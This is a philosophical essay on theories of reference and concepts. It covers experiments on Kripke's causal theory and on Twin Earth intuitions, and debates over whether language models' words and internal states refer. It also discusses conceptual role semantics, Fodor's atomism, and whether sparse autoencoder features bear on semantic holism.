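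Genone and Lombrozo's most useful finding is that the same person could rely on both descriptive and causal information. This rules out the explanation that the group's average looked like a compromise only because some people were pure descriptivists and others pure causal theorists. They suggest that a hybrid theory may fit people's intuitions better than either traditional theory, and leave open how the two factors are related.

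In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested judgments about Twin Earth. The factor they call "causal" is an underlying structure such as H₂O, not a historical chain. Their results therefore concern what makes something water and do not test Kripke's account of how speakers pass words on.

The experimenters recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about water, gold or tigers. In one version, the thing on Twin Earth looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different underlying structure. In the other, its appearance and behavior were different too. Participants could say that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but not in another. The main analysis covers the 391 who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

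When appearances were the same, the two-sense answer was the most popular, chosen by 68% for gold, 54% for water and 42% for tigers. The standard philosophical answer, that the thing is simply not a member, got 26%, 25% and 37%. When appearances differed as well, only 15–25% chose the two-sense answer and 69–81% said that the thing was not a member, which suggests that people weren't choosing the two-sense answer just because it sounds like a compromise.

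In a follow-up experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the compromise separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. When appearances were the same, they gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that there is a sense in which the thing is a member and 4.39 to the claim that there is a sense in which it is not. Both averages are slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate sets of criteria for natural kinds, much as they may say that a painter who works only for money is an artist in one sense but not in another.

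In an earlier experiment by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues, only 17% of people chose the option "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". The wording may partly explain the difference, since "if you think about what it really means to be water" encourages people to look for a deeper sense. But the earlier result makes it doubtful that speakers generally think of such words as having two meanings.

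### Judging and using

Devitt and Porter reject the method behind many of these experiments because a competent speaker can use a word without having reliable opinions about what makes it refer, much as a person can speak grammatically without knowing grammatical theory. They would rather give people a story and see how those people use the word.

Devitt and Porter gave the catoblepas story to 80 people and asked what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Someone who writes that catoblepas never existed is using the word as a description theory predicts, while a causal theory predicts the answer that catoblepas still live in Africa. Devitt and Porter hoped the results would support the causal theory. They discarded 27 unclear answers, and of the rest, 30 were causal and 23 descriptive, a split that chance could easily produce.

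They then asked new participants to judge one statement each. "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages" was true according to 89% of those who saw it, and "Catoblepas did not really exist" was true according to 82.5% of those who saw it. Most people in both groups were confident. When 62 others judged both statements one after the other, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. Their explanations did not suggest that they had two meanings in mind.

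Devitt and Porter concluded that their test was partly at fault. The participants had met the word "catoblepas" only minutes before, so it had no settled meaning in their language, and they had to guess what the experimenters meant. The same criticism applies to Genone and Lombrozo, who, according to Devitt and Porter, used the invented word "tyleritis". Tobia and colleagues avoided this problem by using familiar words, although their stories about other planets may confuse people in other ways. When Devitt and Porot tested names with similar statements, most answers agreed with the causal theory even when the wording favoured the descriptive theory, so the method does not always confuse people.

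Jylkkä defends the use of intuitions. He argues that when philosophers judge that "gold" refers to gaseous gold, they are just classifying the gas as gold, which is the kind of judgment that concepts produce. He adds that such intuitions must determine reference, because otherwise they would not be evidence about it. That last step is doubtful, because thermometer readings are evidence about temperature without determining it, and people's judgments could be related to reference in the same way. But his point about classification weakens the contrast between intuition and use, since someone who calls the gas "gold" is using the word.

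Devitt and Porter conclude from their results that there may be no single theory for all kind terms. Biologists use "echidna" to refer to a group with a common nature, even if they do not yet know what that nature is, which fits a causal theory. They may use "predator" for anything that preys on other animals, which fits a description theory. Devitt and Porter favour a hybrid theory for "water" and "salmon", which matter both to scientists and to people who drink and cook. The best evidence they cite is a later experiment by Tobia and colleagues, which asked people about a fish that scientists had created by modifying the genes of salmon. People were more willing to call it a salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

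This piecemeal approach seems right, though it makes theories of reference harder to test, because a result for one word may not tell us much about the next. Even for a single word like "arthritis", the right theory may depend on the speaker. Burge's patient borrows the word from his doctors, so for him the causal theory and social externalism look correct. Other people may use it for any stiffness that comes with age and ignore what a doctor says, and a description may then determine what they refer to.

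A later study by Jussi Haukioja and colleagues meets some of the objections. They used familiar words and tested both how participants used them and which statements participants accepted. Their Twin Earth results strongly supported the view that the members of a natural kind must share an underlying structure, and no participants contradicted themselves. They also tested the reverse case, a substance that has the structure of water but looks like a greenish mineral and stays solid up to about 800°C. They concluded that appearance matters to some extent too. Devitt and Porter reply that something that behaves so differently probably has a different nature, whatever its formula. Classification in the study was also a matter of degree, which Devitt and Porter think a hybrid theory may explain better than its rivals.

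### Hybrid concepts and hybrid reference

Philosophers also use the word "hybrid" for the view that prototypes, exemplars and theories can together make up a single concept. *The big concepts paper* defends this view, which Machery rejects. Their dispute is about what a thinker stores and uses to classify things, and either side could accept any of the theories of reference in the table.

Jylkkä's own theory shows that the two questions are distinct. He thinks that a natural kind concept has two parts. One is a belief that members of the kind share some underlying essence, even if the thinker has no idea what it is, and this belief determines what the concept refers to. The other consists of prototypes or exemplars, which help the thinker recognise members but have no influence on reference. So on his view a concept such as TIGER has a hybrid structure, but one of two animals that look exactly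 alike can be a tiger while the other is not. Conversely, a concept could be a single unstructured symbol whose reference depends partly on a causal chain and partly on a description that the thinker stores elsewhere. A psychologist who finds that people store both appearances and hidden causes with a concept has therefore learned something about their conception of the kind, but needs a further argument to show that both help determine the concept's reference.

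## Whether a model trained on text can refer

A language model trained only on text has processed many sentences about arthritis but has never encountered a swollen knuckle. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model cannot learn what its words mean. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might learn to imitate their talk about coconuts perfectly, but it could not connect the word "coconut" with coconuts because it has never been on land.

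Their test makes sense on a description theory, which requires speakers to know what distinguishes the thing they are talking about from other things. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch uses cases like Kripke's Feynman example to argue that ordinary speakers often refer to things without this knowledge.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) retells their main example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may get its words in the same way, because its training data are "not just forms, but forms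 with particular histories of meaningful use". Doctors and patients used "arthritis" to write about the disease, and the model learned the word from their writing, so its use of the word may refer to the disease too.

Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, such as "water", and for social kinds, such as "money", because speakers pass these words on in the same way. If that is right, the argument probably also covers "arthritis".

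### The missing intention

Kripke's chain also depends on each new speaker's intention to keep the reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects that a chatbot does not intentionally repeat anything, so no such intention ties its words to its training data. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether models can have it.

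Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions and asks what purpose Kripke's condition serves. People use most names without thinking about whom the names refer to, and a name they have learned keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. An intention matters only when a person first picks up the name, and its purpose is to keep their use consistent with other people's. Koch argues that design serves that purpose in a model, because developers build models to apply words the same way the training texts do.

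Green disputes the phrase "just the same way" in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025). Green argues that models work with vectors based on word statistics, which is not how people seem to learn or use words. Models also can't see a beach ball and describe it as red, and they may be unable to apologise or give warnings. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that developers can build something to continue a practice by a quite different mechanism. On the causal theory, speakers also need not be able to recognise what they refer to, and a person who could not apologise could still refer to Obama.

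Koch's reply succeeds, but the original claim was too strong in another respect. Koch says that design prevents a model from departing from standard use, but design only makes standard use the default. A user can override that default by telling a chatbot that "Napoleon" is the name of an aardvark, and the chatbot will normally use the name that way for the rest of the conversation.

Green proposes to do without the causal theory. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", and the words still have their usual meaning. If dust happened to settle in the shape of that sentence, it would not form words. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, so their words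 keep their standard meaning and reference.

Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention. A person who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not said "go". Grammar also seems too unspecific to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, Koch has not referred to that person. Green could answer that an invented name has no standard reference to keep. But then Green needs to explain what makes a model's "arthritis" the English word rather than a lookalike, and the obvious explanation, that the model got it from people who speak English, relies on the causal chain again.

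### Copying and designing

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join such chains. He argues that training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant meant by his sentences, and Wheeler thinks training likewise makes no use of what writers meant. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which he trusts because it repeats published documentation. But that description is undisputed, and it doesn't settle whether training of this kind can pass on reference.

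Photocopiers give us a good reason to think that a model trained on text can refer. A photocopier responds to light and dark patches, not to words, but if someone copies a biography of Shakespeare, his name on the copy still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), add that this would be true even if the wind blew the page into a malfunctioning machine that copied it by accident. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on a person having used the word to refer. The low-level mechanism does not matter as long as it reliably produces words when it gets words and does not otherwise. Counting how often "and" appears in a text is different because it discards everything except a number.

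The photocopier example also supports a simpler answer to Mallory. The philosopher Jessica Pepp argues that reference doesn't require an intention, so there is no need to find a substitute for one.

Models also write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning. In their first example, a program picks words at random from its training data. Each word it copies refers, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare wrote plays", the sentence means nothing, because the order is an accident. A second program takes a sentence and swaps the names in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models similarly preserve intelligibility, by which they mean that someone could understand the sentence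 by the conventions of English. Models produce mostly intelligible text when trained on English, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Wheeler proposes another source of reference, the intentions of a model's designers. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to just one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. A thermostat's reading can likewise be true because its designers built it to display the temperature. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false for the same reason.

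Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for this idea. Suppose two teams build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if text produced by the chatbot team's model meant something, but identical text from the other team's model meant nothing. Koch's appeal to design avoids this objection if "design" means the way training shaped the model, which is the same for both teams.

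### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can refer to things without any contact with them. But they argue that a model's outputs are still meaningless, because words get their meaning on each occasion from a speaker's intentions, and models lack the right intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that Sita said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though the cricket bat was the better interpretation for her audience. They find the same pattern with pronouns, and with words such as "tall", which depend on a comparison the speaker has in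 mind.

They then extend the point to all words. A string of sounds or letters has no meaning by itself and could have meant other things under different conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so a speaker has to connect with one set of conventions rather than the other. The speaker need not do this consciously. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

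They give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions:

- Software splits text into tokens for efficiency, and the tokens often do not match words or other units of meaning.
- The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so a model's implicit beliefs, if it has any, are about tokens.
- A model picks each token partly at random, while Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one thought.

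The claim about vectors is true only of the first step, where the network has one vector for "bat". At later layers, its activations also depend on the preceding text, so the state that leads a model to write "bat" will probably be different after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. Researchers can swap the two states to test whether the difference affects what the model writes next. If it then writes about batsmen instead of wings, it has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. Evaluating their second premise therefore requires experiments as well as general facts about architecture.

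They also argue that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. But the same is true of patterns in Sita's brain. If her concepts get their content from her history and surroundings, we need a further argument to show why a model's vectors could not get content from the model's history.

The example of the bat also doesn't settle what happens with a word like "arthritis". Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita can report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which sort of bat the other person meant, in which case the content of her report depends on that person's intention. They think people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but Burge's patient relies on his doctors for "arthritis" in much the same way. When a model's training data contain two uses of a name, such as "Aristotle" for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Onassis, Green suggests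 that the context will often settle which person is meant and that otherwise the name is just ambiguous.

### Names that nobody has used before

Derivative reference does not explain how a name that the model itself invents could refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to make up a new name for a historical figure of its choice and then describe that person. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But nobody in the training data called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the model cannot have copied the reference from anyone. A model can also draw a new picture out of text characters, name its parts and describe them. This case is harder because the parts did not exist until the model drew them.

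If models have no intentions, any reference in their output would presumably have to come from some human's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates besides the writers of the training data. The people who rank a model's answers cannot be essential, because a model with only pretraining could probably do the task well enough. The designers' intentions could differ between two copies of the same model. A user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but a random process could have generated the prompt. Readers are the best candidate, but theories that rely on readers tend to imply that too many things have meaning. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn something from the croak, but it would not be a word.

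Lederman and Mahowald's preferred solution is that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if attributing them gives an explanation of its behaviour that is accurate, applies to many situations and is easy to use. Someone who tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history can attribute that belief to the model and predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. This is far easier than calculating with billions of weights. On this view, a model can introduce a name just as a person does. Interpretationism does not require consciousness or any particular internal structure, and Lederman and Mahowald note that many philosophers already attribute beliefs to fish.

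This argument is only as strong as the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the alternative that the new name doesn't refer but most other text from models does. The description in their example fits Robespierre, but also fits his ally Saint-Just quite well, since he sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something other than the text has to make the difference. Researchers could look for it inside the model by checking whether the activations at "Marion Starlight" carry the information that the model uses for Robespierre, and whether replacing it with the information for Saint-Just changes what the model writes next. Interpretationists would not require such evidence, but it would help with a case that behaviour doesn't settle.

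### Deference and credit scores

Butlin (2021) denied that GPT-3 could represent rashes, but in the same paper he used social externalism to argue that chatbots could share human concepts. A chatbot whose task concerns the world outside language, such as diagnosing illnesses, might share the concept ARTHRITIS by deferring to people who know more, as Burge's patient does, even though it can't perceive joints.

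It is unclear what would count as deference in a chatbot. Burge's patient gave up his belief when his doctor corrected him, but chatbots often agree with anyone who corrects them. A fairer test would use two separate conversations, one in which a rheumatologist says that arthritis cannot occur in muscle and another in which an anonymous user says that it can. A model that accepts only the rheumatologist's correction, rather than both, is at least behaving like Burge's patient. Training might also count as a kind of deference, since it adjusts the model towards the community's usage, but this adjustment stops when training ends.

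Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, propose revising theories of reference so that they no longer presuppose a human speaker. They imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The bank explains that the network has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections, and shows her the calculation for her case, which begins with a list of about 100,000 numbers. None of this explains why "550" is a judgment about credit and not about something else.

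The network's history is more helpful. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs matched the scores human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program could have predicted people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever conclude that researchers who look for content in a network's computations often misunderstand how a system gets its content. They compare this to studying the molecules of a banknote to find out why it is valuable.

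Their method, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to take a theory designed for people and remove whatever is special to people. Koch applies it to Evans's theory of the dominant causal source. He replaces the speaker's beliefs in that theory with the model's stored data about which words occur near a name. The model got these data from human writers, so the name refers to the main source of the writers' information.

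Such revisions are reasonable if the human features are incidental, but the method does not show which ones are. Someone could call the intention in Kripke's theory incidental and remove it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that it was the important part. The photocopier is better evidence than the method, because it involves no intention to copy the name, yet most people would agree that the copied word refers.

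### The word and the internal state

Most of these arguments are about the words in a model's output. Koch explicitly defends only semantic reference, which is reference by the words, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. Interpretability researchers usually want to know whether an internal state, such as the clinic's arthritis direction, refers to something, and the answer can differ from the answer for the words.

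When a photocopier prints "arthritis", the word refers to the disease, but nothing inside the machine does. A network that sorts X-ray images might have an internal state that refers to arthritis without having any words. The difference between outputs and internal states also matters for SmartCredit, a network that a bank uses to score credit. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank says that it means nothing by itself, which could be true even if the network's final output, 550, is a credit score.

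Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate these questions. Mandelkern and Linzen may be right that the word "arthritis" refers when a model with only pretraining produces it, and Butlin may be right that such a model has no concept of arthritis. An argument about the word supports a conclusion about the direction only if the direction is related to the model's word roughly as a person's concept is related to the person's word. To support this premise, the clinic's researchers would need to show that the direction helps determine when the model writes "arthritis". They should also check that it responds to the French "arthrite" and to descriptions of the disease that do not name it. If it responds only to the English word, it may just be a state for recognising that word.

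### What each theory makes of the evidence

Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism has a consequence for interpretability, but they accept that internal states may partly determine content. How much internal states contribute depends on the theory of reference. The rest of this analysis is inferred from the theories, and none of these philosophers defends it.

On a purely causal theory, we can learn little about what a model refers to from its internal structure. Suppose two models have identical weights, but one learned from our texts and the other from texts written in Burge's second community, where "arthritis" covers a wider group of ailments. Every probe and intervention would give the same results for both models, but their directions for "arthritis" would refer to different things. Internal evidence can therefore identify which state is connected to the word, but not what that state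 refers to.

On a description theory, researchers could learn nearly everything about what a direction refers to from the model's internal structure. If they knew the whole description that the model associates with the direction, they would only have to find out what in the world fits it.

On a hybrid theory, reference requires both a causal link and a description. Internal evidence is then needed to show that the direction refers to arthritis, but it isn't enough, because the causal link lies outside the network. It can still rule out that the direction refers to arthritis, if the model associates no suitable description with it.

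The differences matter most when the description is partly false. Suppose the clinic's researchers amplify the direction in many contexts and find that the model then produces eight claims about a condition: that it is painful, stiffens the fingers in the morning, makes jars hard to open, involves inflammation, can last for years, is more common in older people, is treated by rheumatologists, and can spread to the thigh muscles. The first seven claims are true of arthritis and the last is false, but all eight are true of the wider group of ailments from Burge's second community. Suppose also that the model learned the word from people who used it for arthritis.

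| Theory | Does the direction refer to arthritis? | Does it refer to the wider group? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | No |
| Descriptive, best fit | No | Yes |
| Both factors necessary, whole description must be true | No | No |
| Both factors necessary, a general description such as "disease" is enough | Yes | No |
| Either factor sufficient, best fit | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.6 | Yes | No |

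Under the weighted theory, arthritis scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7/8, or about 0.94, and the wider group scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If the causal link had a weight of only 0.3, the scores would be about 0.91 and 0.7. Both would then pass, and there might be no fact about which condition the direction refers to. The measurements inside the network are the same in every row, so no further experiment on the network could show which row is correct.

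To measure the descriptive factor, researchers have to change the direction, record which of the model's claims change with it, and ask doctors which of those claims are true. Asking the model "What is arthritis?" is not enough, because the answer may come from other parts of the network. Researchers also have to decide which claims belong to the description that fixes reference, and the network's activations do not mark which ones do. Koch raises this problem about names. It is hard to say whether the meaning of "Barack Obama" includes his becoming president, or his exact share of the vote.

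The causal factor requires evidence about training. Researchers would have to identify the documents that shaped the direction, perhaps by training small models with and without certain groups of documents and comparing the results. They would then have to find out what the writers were talking about. If most of the influential documents came from people who call any stiffness "arthritis", then on Evans's or Devitt's theory the direction might refer to the wider group, and the "yes" in the causal row would be wrong. Researchers would also have to check that erasing the direction makes the model use the word "arthritis" less well, since otherwise the causal chain may run through some other state. The clinic's researchers could do the erasure in an afternoon, but they probably couldn't study the documents, because developers seldom publish their training data.

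## Inferring with a concept and applying it

A person can refer to arthritis while knowing very little about it. Many philosophers think that to have the concept ARTHRITIS, a thinker must also be able to use it in certain ways, such as inferring that a woman's joints are inflamed from the fact that she has arthritis. If they are right, the clinic's researchers would have to show both that their model's arthritis direction has the right connection to the disease and that the model reasons with it.

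### Peacocke's rules for conjunction

Christopher Peacocke gives the most exact account of this kind in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*. He identifies each concept by its possession condition, which has the form "F is the concept C such that, to have C, a thinker must meet condition A(C)". To avoid circularity, the condition must not describe the thinker as already thinking with F.

His simplest example is conjunction, the concept English speakers express with "and". A thinker has it if the thinker finds inferences of these forms "primitively compelling", and does so because they have these forms:

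- from the two premises *p* and *q*, infer *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q*, infer *p*
- from *p* C *q*, infer *q*

"Primitively compelling" means that the thinker does not derive the inferences from anything else or think they need further support. The requirement about form excludes someone who accepts "it is cold and raining, so it is raining" only because he can see the rain.

If we assume that the inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, these rules also give C the full truth table of "and". The first rule makes *p* C *q* true when *p* and *q* are both true. The second makes it false when *p* is false, and the third makes it false when *q* is false.

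On Peacocke's theory, a possession condition has to determine what the concept contributes to the truth of a thought, and some sets of rules fail to do this. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets one infer "*p* tonk *q*" from *p*, and *q* from "*p* tonk *q*". When *p* is true and *q* is false, the first rule requires "*p* tonk *q*" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so on Peacocke's theory there is no concept TONK.

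Researchers could test a language model for conjunction by giving it premises about invented things, so that it cannot rely on memorised facts, and having it answer without writing out any steps. They would need to look inside the model to find out whether it infers because of the form of the premises, since Othello-GPT's heuristics show that a network can get right answers from many local rules. If disabling one component ruined inferences with "and" on every subject and left other reasoning intact, that would be good evidence that the model uses a general rule.

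Nobody can write a similar list for ARTHRITIS. Peacocke's condition for possessing a concept like RED involves visual experience, since the thinker must be willing to apply the concept to things that look a certain way. A model trained only on text would fail that condition no matter how well it reasoned about colours.

### Conceptual role semantics

Conceptual role semantics generalises from cases like conjunction. It holds that a concept's meaning comes from its role in a thinker's mental life, including the inferences it takes part in. Ned Block, who defended the view in 1986, counted the concept's links to perception and action as part of this role.

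Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, borrow an example from Block. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration to one another, though it does not quite define them. Most people who use it have only a vague idea of what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about it are still meaningful. Block himself thought that a concept's relations to other concepts were only half of its meaning, and that the other half was a relation to the world, which fixes what the concept refers to.

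Robert Brandom's version concerns what a thinker ought to infer rather than what the thinker actually infers. He compares a person who says "that's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sounds whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person has also taken on a commitment to the thing being coloured and not green, and other people are entitled to ask for reasons. For Brandom, people have concepts because they can keep track of such commitments, both their own and each other's. This makes sense of mistakes like that of Burge's patient, who infers that his thigh trouble could be arthritis when, by the standards he accepts, he ought not to.

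### Fodor's alternative

Jerry Fodor denied that any particular inference is necessary for having a concept. In his 1998 book *Concepts*, he says that to have the concept DOORKNOB is to have a mental representation "locked" to the property of being a doorknob. This means there is a lawful link by which doorknobs, because they are doorknobs, would cause the thinker to use that representation.

In Fodor's account, beliefs may help to maintain the link between a concept and the property it represents. A rheumatologist's theories and blood tests connect her ARTHRITIS to the disease, and a patient's trust in her connects his. They have the same concept because both links lead to the same property, and neither set of beliefs is part of having the concept. Fodor distinguishes errors from correct uses by which link depends on the other. Bees set off a frog's fly-detecting state only because flies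 do. Breaking the link to flies would also break the link to bees, but breaking the link to bees would leave the link to flies intact. The state therefore represents flies, and its response to bees is an error.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) collects Fodor's reasons for rejecting definitions. Philosophers have defined very few words apart from "bachelor" and "vixen". Children do not seem to learn simple meanings first and then combine them into complicated ones. And some concepts cannot be divided into the parts that a definition requires. If RED consisted of COLOURED plus another part, one should be able to think of that other part alone, but anything that separates red from the other colours already picks out a colour.

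Fodor also relied on W. V. Quine's argument that nobody can say, without going in a circle, which inferences belong to a word's meaning and which only reflect beliefs about the thing. Burge's patient illustrates the difficulty. He rejects "arthritis affects only joints", which is as good a candidate for a required inference as any, yet he can still have false beliefs about arthritis. The difficulty extends to logic. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee argued that modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, has exceptions. His colleagues thought he was mistaken about conditionals, but they did not think he had lost the concept IF.

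Fodor's view is most convincing for concepts such as DOORKNOB and ARTHRITIS and least convincing for AND, so there may be no single theory that fits every concept. AND has nothing in the world to be locked to in the way that DOORKNOB is locked to doorknobs. It is also hard to believe that someone has the concept AND if he never sees why "*p* and *q*" implies *p*.

Interpretability researchers can much more easily show that a model meets Fodor's standard than Peacocke's or Brandom's. A direction that scores high on messages from people with arthritis, because they have arthritis, might meet Fodor's standard even if the model drew no sensible conclusions from it. The researchers would still have to show that the direction responds to the disease itself and not just to the way people write about it.

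### Roles learned from text

Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models have probably already acquired much of what gives human concepts their meaning. The field was divided when they wrote. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

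Piantadosi and Hill use postage stamps as their example. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept. They think the concept's role determines it. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When a new form of payment such as the credit card appears, POSTAGE STAMP changes with it, and people know at once that they can buy stamps with a card.

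The next step in the argument is that text contains information about such roles, because people used their concepts when they wrote it. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements, and a model might similarly infer the relations among concepts from the sentences those relations produced. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result that measurements of a single quantity over time are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system. This result shows that intuition is a poor guide to how much can be recovered from a narrow record, though it doesn't show that text contains enough information about concepts.

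In "Meaning without reference in large language models", Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for WATER but not for JUSTICE, and accept that a text-only model may lack it. They also insist that nobody can settle what a model means from its architecture or training task, and that one has to study how its internal states relate to one another.

The argument about stamps does not show that reference is unimportant. Nobody has imagined pheromone stamps, but on a causal theory, a person can refer to gold without having imagined gaseous gold. The example works because people define stamps by their use. It gives little support to a similar account of ARTHRITIS, because the disease may turn out to differ from everything in the concept's role.

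### Holism, truth and statistics

Millière and Buckner list the standard objections to this use of conceptual role. One is that it leads to holism, the view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all or most other concepts. If every inference counts, then learning that arthritis is more common in older people changes the concept ARTHRITIS, and with it every concept connected to ARTHRITIS. A doctor and a patient would never share the concept, so they could not disagree about arthritis. If only some inferences count, a defender of conceptual role has to say which ones, and faces Quine's problem.

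Peacocke chooses the second option, and he can name the inferences for conjunction. For ordinary concepts, most defenders of inferential role say that people need only have similar concepts, not identical ones. This reply seems sensible, but it needs a way to measure similarity.

Another objection is that conceptual role does not determine when a thought is true. The rules for conjunction did so only with an added assumption about truth, and conjunction is an unusually simple case. Putnam's Oscar and his double make the same inferences with "water", yet their thoughts are about different liquids. Block accepts this, and his two-factor theory gets truth conditions from the second factor. A defender of language models can do the same, but must still settle whether models refer. Millière and Buckner add that Block wondered whether a role is a kind of content or merely helps to determine content.

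Their most serious worry is that the statistical patterns a model learns may only simulate inference. This combines two worries, one of which is causal. A model may produce "her joints are inflamed" after "she has arthritis" because the phrases often occur together, and not because of any internal state that stands for the disease. Experiments can test this, and in some cases researchers have answered the question. Grindrod describes how researchers at Anthropic traced a model's processing of "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states became active, then one for Texas, which raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a bare association between "Dallas" and "Austin" cannot explain.

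The other worry is that inference, in Brandom's sense, is normative. Whoever infers is answerable for the inference, and a causal chain through a Texas feature is not answerable for anything. A functional theory could supply a standard, since a state can fail to perform the function it acquired in training. But this is probably not the kind of standard Brandom has in mind, since his depends on a practice of asking for and giving reasons. Chatbots take part in something like this practice, but a chatbot that withdraws a correct claim as soon as a user objects is not keeping track of its commitments.

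Millière and Buckner also point out that Block's roles begin with perception and end with action, and that language models have neither in any straightforward way. This objection is weaker for models that take in images and operate software than for models that only complete text.

### Do separate features refute holism?

The thousands of separate features that sparse autoencoders find seem relevant to holism. Grindrod asks what picture of meaning language models suggest, without assuming that the picture is true of human language.

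In earlier work he and his colleagues argued that the picture is holistic. A model represents each word as a position in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. A word's neighbours matter rather than the position itself, which will be different in another model. Two models treat "arthritis" alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. They were answering Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that holists have no usable notion of similar meaning.

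Features suggest a different picture. Perhaps "king" has its meaning because it combines features for masculinity, royalty and leadership, and is close to "queen" because they share features. One could argue that this must be so, because an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet, cut each sheet into ten columns, and find the same columns in many words. The columns would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

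He then looks at the features themselves. In a small model that Anthropic studied, four features were noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. They responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to contexts that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first captures nearly all of the word's meaning, so the analysis hardly breaks that meaning down. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B included features for roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries, which are not plausible building blocks for other meanings. The problem is worse in larger autoencoders, one of which had 34 million features, far more than there are words to analyse. Training an autoencoder to use few features at a time can also produce odd ones, such as a feature for women's names other than "Lily".

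Grindrod concludes that features are further items on the same level as words, with neighbours of their own, rather than parts of word meanings, so they can belong to the holistic network. He sees one difficulty, which is that there is always a third direction between any two, and this would seem to put infinitely many features in the network. He answers that meanings do not work like that, since we do not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

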